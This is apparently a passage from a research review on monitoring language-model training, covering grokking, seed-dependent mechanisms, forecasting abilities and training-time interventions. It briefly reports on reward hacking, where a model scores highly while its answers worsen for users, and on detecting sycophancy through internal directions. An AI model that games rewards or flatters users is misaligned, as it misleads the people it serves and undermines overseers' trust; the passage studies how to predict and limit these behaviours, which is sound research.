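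It is less certain whether grokking itself matters for large models. Nanda and colleagues' network trained on the same roughly 3,800 pairs 40,000 times with strong weight decay, and it did not grok without regularization. Developers train large language models on vast datasets with far less repetition. Barez and colleagues find no evidence that the quantitative results carry over. However, the work on syntactic attention and a 2025 study of factual recall support the broader pattern of a mechanism forming before the ability. In the 2025 study, attention circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was flat, and performance then improved rapidly.

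### Different seeds, different mechanisms

*PolyPythias* found training largely stable across seeds, but the mechanisms inside the models can vary. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the attention heads most responsible for distinguishing word senses appeared in different layers depending on the seed. They also cite work on models near the threshold of acquiring an ability, where random variation produced clusters of models with different internal mechanisms and ways of generalizing.

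Networks also vary in how they perform modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that they use different numbers of frequencies, and that changing the training settings can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms. A monitor that tracked only the five frequencies from Nanda and colleagues' main run could therefore miss the same ability forming in another run.

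### Forecasting before training ends

To be useful to developers, an early-warning sign must let them predict an ability before it appears. Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence for such signs is retrospective. Researchers analyzed a fully formed mechanism, defined a measure from it, and then computed that measure on saved checkpoints. They already knew when the ability would appear, and a sign chosen this way might also occur in training runs where no ability follows.

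Some studies do make forecasts, though mostly from behavior rather than from mechanisms:

- New abilities: fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in less capable models. By measuring how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, researchers used small models to predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing.
- Rare harmful answers: from the highest probabilities of a harmful answer in a small sample of queries, a 2025 study extrapolated the risk to as many as a thousand times more queries.
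- Reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in training while its answers get worse for users: a 2026 model used signs such as falling output diversity to predict it. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that didn't, it would rank the first as riskier 82 per cent of the time.
- Memorization: partly trained checkpoints predict which passages a large model will memorize better than smaller finished models do. But Biderman and colleagues still consider the problem open.

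Forecasting from internal signals has progressed most in fine-tuning. Researchers can find a direction in a model's internal vectors that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, and movement along that direction during fine-tuning correlates strongly with changes in the model's personality. They can also use the direction before fine-tuning to flag training examples likely to produce the trait, or during fine-tuning to limit the trait.

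A complete system would monitor such a quantity at every checkpoint, correct the training when the quantity crossed preset limits, and check that the problem did not return. Barez and colleagues found no published system that does all of this at scale. The timing of a correction may also be hard to choose. Chen and colleagues used a penalty to suppress syntactic attention for different lengths of time. After 100,000 training steps, the models performed worst if the penalty had ended just as the competing strategy was emerging.
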